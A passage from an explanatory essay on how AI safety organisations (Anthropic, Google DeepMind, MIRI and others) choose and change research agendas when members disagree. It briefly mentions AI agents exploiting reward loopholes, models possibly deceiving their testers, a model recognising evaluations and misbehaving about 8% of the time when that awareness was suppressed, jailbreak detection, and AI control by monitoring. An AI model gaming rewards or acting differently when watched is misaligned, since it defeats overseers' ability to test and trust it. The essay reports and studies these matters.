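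This is an example of a neutral party checking a disputed result, but it doesn't show that the society's rules caused the success. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with centrally planned agents, or with agents that have no institutions, on the same computing budget. They suspect a planner would have needed to know in advance that the accounting was the important question. The nearest existing comparison, which they cite, involved 16 agents. In it, a network with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

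The early rounds did expose some problems with the institutions. On average, the boldness judge scored proposals about twelve points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether bold proposals are scarce or the judge is too harsh, but they can find out by changing the judge's instructions and scoring the same proposals again. If the panel averages its scores, a judge who takes twelve points off every proposal won't change the ranking, but one who is harsher on some kinds of work than on others could.

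One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred, because an agent can write one with very little effort. In another case, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results. Teams that share infrastructure may be less independent than they look, and two human camps that share code and data face the same danger.

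How well the findings carry over to people depends on what the experimenter varies. If a new rule for ranking proposals makes the funded projects more alike, it could easily have the same effect when a human committee applies it to similar proposals. But a maverick agent has no career to risk, and agents don't resign over a portfolio that seems unfair. A simulation that leaves out morale can't show whether camp 2 would work harder under proportional control than under a majority vote.

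The agents' apparent diversity may also be shallow. Tang and Yang found that AI-generated research ideas lack variety, and Asaria and colleagues cite another study in which only about 5% of 4,000 such ideas were not duplicates. Telling one agent to be a maverick and another a sceptic gives them different roles, but perhaps not different beliefs about what can succeed. Two human camps may have formed their beliefs over years of separate experience.

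Research City could still provide some of the missing evidence about tractability. Its principal investigators already write down why they decline a project, and the society keeps these documents. If the investigators also had to state a probability of success for every proposal, an experimenter could fund a random selection of the proposals they disagreed about most and compare the results with those of projects that everyone thought moderately promising.

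## What have AI safety organisations done?

Human research groups can't easily fund a random selection of disputed projects and compare the results, but several AI safety organisations have published accounts of how they chose or changed their agendas. Most of these accounts come from the people who made the decisions, often after the fact, so they are better evidence of why an organisation made a choice than of whether the choice was right.

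### A portfolio for the whole field

One response to disagreement is to let each group choose its own approach and rely on the field for variety. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like, teams should work under different assumptions, which makes it more likely that some of them will be right.

One such assumption concerns how closely future systems will resemble today's. If they are similar, researchers can learn a lot from experiments on current systems. For example, if today's AI agents find loopholes in the rewards they are trained on, later ones will probably find cleverer loopholes. If future systems are very different, it makes more sense to reason from first principles. Krakovna's impression was that safety researchers in industry assumed more similarity than those at MIRI.

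Krakovna also looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were working under. One was that a general AI might consist of many separately trained parts, some of which could check the others. Krakovna thought work on reward loopholes was too abstract and needed more experiments, and that work on preventing harmful side effects needed a more abstract account of what a side effect is.

By this standard, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the reasonable assumptions. Krakovna valued MIRI's controversial research because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. Dung and Mai later gave similar advice about safety techniques.

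If the field as a whole is diverse, a single group doesn't have to be. But nobody assigns people across the field, and Krakovna gave no way to decide which assumptions are reasonable or how many people should work on each. Krakovna looked to grantmakers to keep the field varied, and mentioned a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. A lottery would give proposals based on unusual assumptions a chance of funding without requiring reviewers to agree about those assumptions, although an assumption would still receive little funding if few people proposed to work on it.

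### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out one company's research portfolio. Anthropic took no strong position on how hard making advanced AI safe would be, and divided the possibilities into three scenarios. It also distinguished two kinds of safety research. "Alignment capabilities" meant developing training methods that make models safer, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles. "Alignment science" meant finding out how safe models are, through work such as mechanistic interpretability and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

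| Scenario | What alignment capabilities are for | What alignment science is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic: existing methods are already largely sufficient | Helping developers train beneficial systems | Demonstrating that those systems are safe |
| Intermediate: catastrophe is possible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Possibly preventing the catastrophe | Making sure that the remaining risk is low |
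| Pessimistic: the problem is essentially unsolvable | Revealing, by failing, that the problem can't be solved | Building a convincing case for halting development |

Anthropic could justify the same project to people with very different expectations. Optimists and pessimists would both want good tests, the optimists to show that a system is safe and the pessimists to show that it isn't. The two camps in the running example have no project they would both support in this way, because work on A is useless if only B can work.

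In this plan, interpretability would help check whether the other methods had worked. If they seemed to succeed, Anthropic expected to have models that passed even very hard tests. That could mean the problem was easy, or that the models had learned to deceive their testers. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability". It called interpretability research a big, risky bet.

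Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios and no figures for how many people did each kind of research, which are the numbers a divided group would argue about. It expected alignment capabilities to be its most useful work if safety proved tractable, and expected to depend more on alignment science the harder the problem was. Two employees could accept the whole document and still disagree about where the next ten hires should go. Anthropic also promised to change direction if the evidence favoured other work, but didn't say what evidence would be enough.

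Anthropic published a later list of open problems, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, in 2025. Its Alignment Science team asked its members to describe problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into categories. One category, absent from the 2023 directions, was AI control, which means using safeguards such as monitoring so that a model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Asking every member gives minority interests a place without forcing the team to rank them. But the team said it lacked the capacity to work on many of these problems, so the list shows what its members value, not how they divide their time. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with copies of Claude as alignment researchers, described earlier, show that the company is also working on automating alignment research, but not how much effort it puts into this.

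### Choosing work at Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He explained how the team chooses its work in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and released in June 2026.

The team assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labour. It therefore roughly forecasts which problems will become important over the next three months to five years, and prepares for those. For example, Shah's median estimate is that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning will remain possible for about another four years, so the team is already considering what to do after that. Shah thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem with superintelligence in advance.

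Under this rule, an agenda that would help only with superintelligence gets little attention, however much it could achieve. That is reasonable if progress is as smooth as the team expects. If it isn't, the team may have too little time to start the work it postponed, which gives other groups a reason to plan further ahead.

Shah also said that over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who would get obvious improvements into the product, relative to people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. The team has plenty of ideas but can implement only a few at a time.

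An agenda's chance of being useful to a company depends on whether the company adopts its methods as well as on the science. Suppose one method has a 0.5 chance of working but only a 0.1 chance of adoption if it works, while a simpler method has a 0.3 chance of working and a 0.6 chance of adoption. The first has a 0.05 chance of making the product safer, and the second a 0.18 chance. Colleagues who disagree about which method to pursue may agree about the science but disagree about what the company will adopt.

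Shah therefore advises outside researchers who want a company to use their work soon to ask someone there before they start, and to offer a solution or a way of measuring something. If everyone followed this advice, more researchers would work on problems the companies already recognise, and fewer would cover the neglected assumptions that Krakovna cared about. Shah accepts that research with other aims is also worth doing.

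### Testing sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have published a much more detailed account of changing their minds about sparse autoencoders. These are small neural networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognise. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were applying sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying the basic science behind them.

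The team had no list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. It reasoned that if the method was ever going to achieve something ambitious, it should already be able to do something useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method on detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,850 others, including new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards). They expected a detector based on a few understandable features to rely less on accidental patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

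For comparison, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, and further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

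Smith and colleagues would not have changed course because of this test alone. They also considered known defects in the method and negative results from other projects. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods did about as well even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. Two members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote that study, so it was not fully independent evidence.

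The team decided to do less basic research on sparse autoencoders but to keep using them as a tool. It turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. It said it might return to that basic research if it saw significant progress on the method's main problems or an especially promising new direction.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the autoencoders' failure in the test was weak evidence about how well the method works, because even an autoencoder that broke a model's activity down perfectly might not produce a better detector. Marks also argued that when a simple technique that requires no understanding of the model does better, this should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not just of autoencoders. In reply, the team acknowledged that its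 members disagreed about how much weight to give the test. One researcher who had worked on the early experiments had become more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole and had mostly moved to other topics.

Marks also had a different view of what interpretability is for. Marks guessed that only about 35% of its expected value came from finding problems nobody had anticipated, and suspected that the DeepMind researchers thought nearly all of it did. Marks saw more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when researchers can't collect examples of exactly what they want to detect. People with different aims could accept all of the experiment's results and still disagree about whether to continue the agenda.

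Later evidence mostly supports the team's decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but this test avoids Marks's objection because it checks the features themselves.

Before the team ran its test, *EIS XIII* (2024) had argued that research on sparse autoencoders relied on selected examples and hadn't shown that they were competitive on practical tasks. The team kept working on them for much of 2024. Its own failed test may have persuaded it more than outside criticism did, although the criticism may also have prompted the test.

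### From one method to a whole agenda

In December 2025 the same team extended the change from one method to its whole agenda. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It now looks for safety problems where its skills give it a comparative advantage, and measures progress by "proxy tasks", which researchers can attempt now as stand-ins for a goal involving future systems.

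The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not misbehave in any of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress this awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers only partly understood the model, and their method was much simpler than a sparse autoencoder.

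The DeepMind team admits to "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 research. It had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few active features, without knowing how accurate they had to be for any practical purpose. It now tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and recommends extending an exploration no more than once.

This kind of limit saves time but loses some good ideas. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are good, and half the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones show promise within two weeks. The team would continue with 14 ideas, five of them good, and drop five good ideas that needed longer. That loss is acceptable if other groups give ideas more time, but if every group used the same limit, nobody would pursue the good ideas that develop slowly.

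A five-person team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, is more patient. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a model's "assistant" character consists of before they reached anything testable. The DeepMind researchers think this approach suits Lindsey's team because it has good judgement and early access to new models, which have more left to discover.

Richard Ngo argued in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. Ngo feared that a new generation of researchers would give up on understanding intelligence deeply without knowing what they had given up. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability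 Trap* adds that interpretability has to compete on the same measures with methods that need fewer resources, so the work that survives is the work that scores well, which may not produce understanding.

Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, but agree that part of the field should do it. They call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". As in Krakovna's proposal, they rely on other groups to pursue the work they have mostly stopped doing.

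### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI made a larger change, from technical research to communication and policy. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about international agreements. Both changes in their estimates of tractability favoured policy. No single experiment like DeepMind's could have settled these judgements about science and politics.

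MIRI set up a communications team and a technical governance team, which studies regulations that could keep working as AI becomes more capable than people. The governance team started with two people and planned to have five to eight by the end of 2024. MIRI continued some alignment research, though much less than before.

When MIRI (2024) announced the new strategy, one reader wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to policy and outreach. MIRI avoided part of this problem by hiring new people. Money was also a constraint. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) reported that it had two years of reserves and was unsure about funding after that.

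MIRI still tries several approaches within the new agenda. In its 2025 fundraiser, it asked donors for the freedom to try various unusual things, each with a small chance of working (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI's updates, its work in autumn 2026 included a memo on what Chinese officials have said about international AI governance and a channel for AI news and analysis called AI StopWatch. It was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

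The field may have lost more from the change than the number of people involved suggests. Krakovna had valued MIRI's research because nobody else worked under the same assumptions, and the first few people on an agenda often add the most. But if MIRI's leaders were right that the research couldn't succeed in time, the field lost little. A group should be more certain that an agenda has failed before leaving it if almost nobody else is working on it.

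### Leaving to start another group

People who disagree with their group's direction can also leave and work on their preferred agenda elsewhere. Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic said that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on the most advanced models, in an institution that prioritised safety. This reason concerns research direction, but Anthropic didn't mention any dispute with OpenAI.

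Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is a more recent example. Irving told Reed (2026) in June that the leading AI companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control. He thinks the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, and he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Resolution is therefore pursuing a portfolio of neglected agendas. Irving says he is doing this to fill a gap in the field, not because he lost an argument with colleagues. Shah's team plans for smooth progress, so the two groups cover different assumptions.

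Whether a departure widens the spread of agendas depends on what the old group was doing. Suppose all twelve researchers, nine in camp 1 and three in camp 2, work on A. If camp 2 leaves to work on B, the total chance of success rises from 0.486 to 0.526 by camp 1's estimates, and from 0.097 to 0.390 by camp 2's. Even if running the new organisation takes up one of the three people, the chance still rises to 0.512 by camp 1's estimates and 0.319 by camp 2's, so both camps should welcome the split.

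But suppose the group had averaged its estimates and put seven people on A and five on B. When camp 2 leaves, the remaining nine all share camp 1's estimates. They see three outsiders working on B, so they put everyone on A. B loses two people because its supporters no longer influence their former colleagues, and camp 2's estimate falls from 0.476 to 0.390. The new group would have to recruit two people just to restore the earlier effort on B.

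The old group also loses its critics. Initial disagreement improved decisions in the hiring experiments described earlier, and nine people who all believe in A may take longer to notice that it is failing. A separate group can test A's results more independently than colleagues could, but only if its members still care about those results.

People who leave a company may also find it harder to get their work adopted. Shah thinks company safety teams probably have the most influence over which technical measures are used to make AI systems safe. A dissenter who stays may do more good by getting one neglected idea into the product than by working on five elsewhere, especially if the company would ignore results from outside.

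### What the public accounts leave out

The table compares who made the decisions, what persuaded them, and what is publicly known about people who disagreed.

| Case | Who decided | What persuaded them | People who disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2023 portfolio | The company, which named no individuals | Uncertainty about how hard safety is | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind's safety team | The team, using informal forecasts | Problems expected within five years, and the difficulty of adoption | Not mentioned |
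| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | The team, which says Google gives it a lot of autonomy | Poor results on practical tasks | Still disagreed about the evidence and about curiosity-driven work |
| MIRI | Its leaders | Less hope for alignment research and more for international agreements | Some alignment research continued |

These accounts don't show how many people each organisation moved. An outside survey of the field, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. That estimate covers many organisations, so it doesn't show how any one team divides its staff.

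The organisations also didn't publish their members' credences from before and after each decision, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a team looks united because the evidence persuaded everyone, because the doubters left, or because it never hired any. Pressure from an employer is just as hard to detect. The DeepMind researchers deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and they may be right, but a company can influence its researchers through hiring and promotion without telling them what to study.

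Groups that explain themselves in public may also be unusual. One commenter thanked Nanda for explaining the team's change and remarked that "most people pivot quietly." Even Nanda's team didn't say how many of its members held each view, or whether those who wanted more curiosity-driven research got any time to do it.
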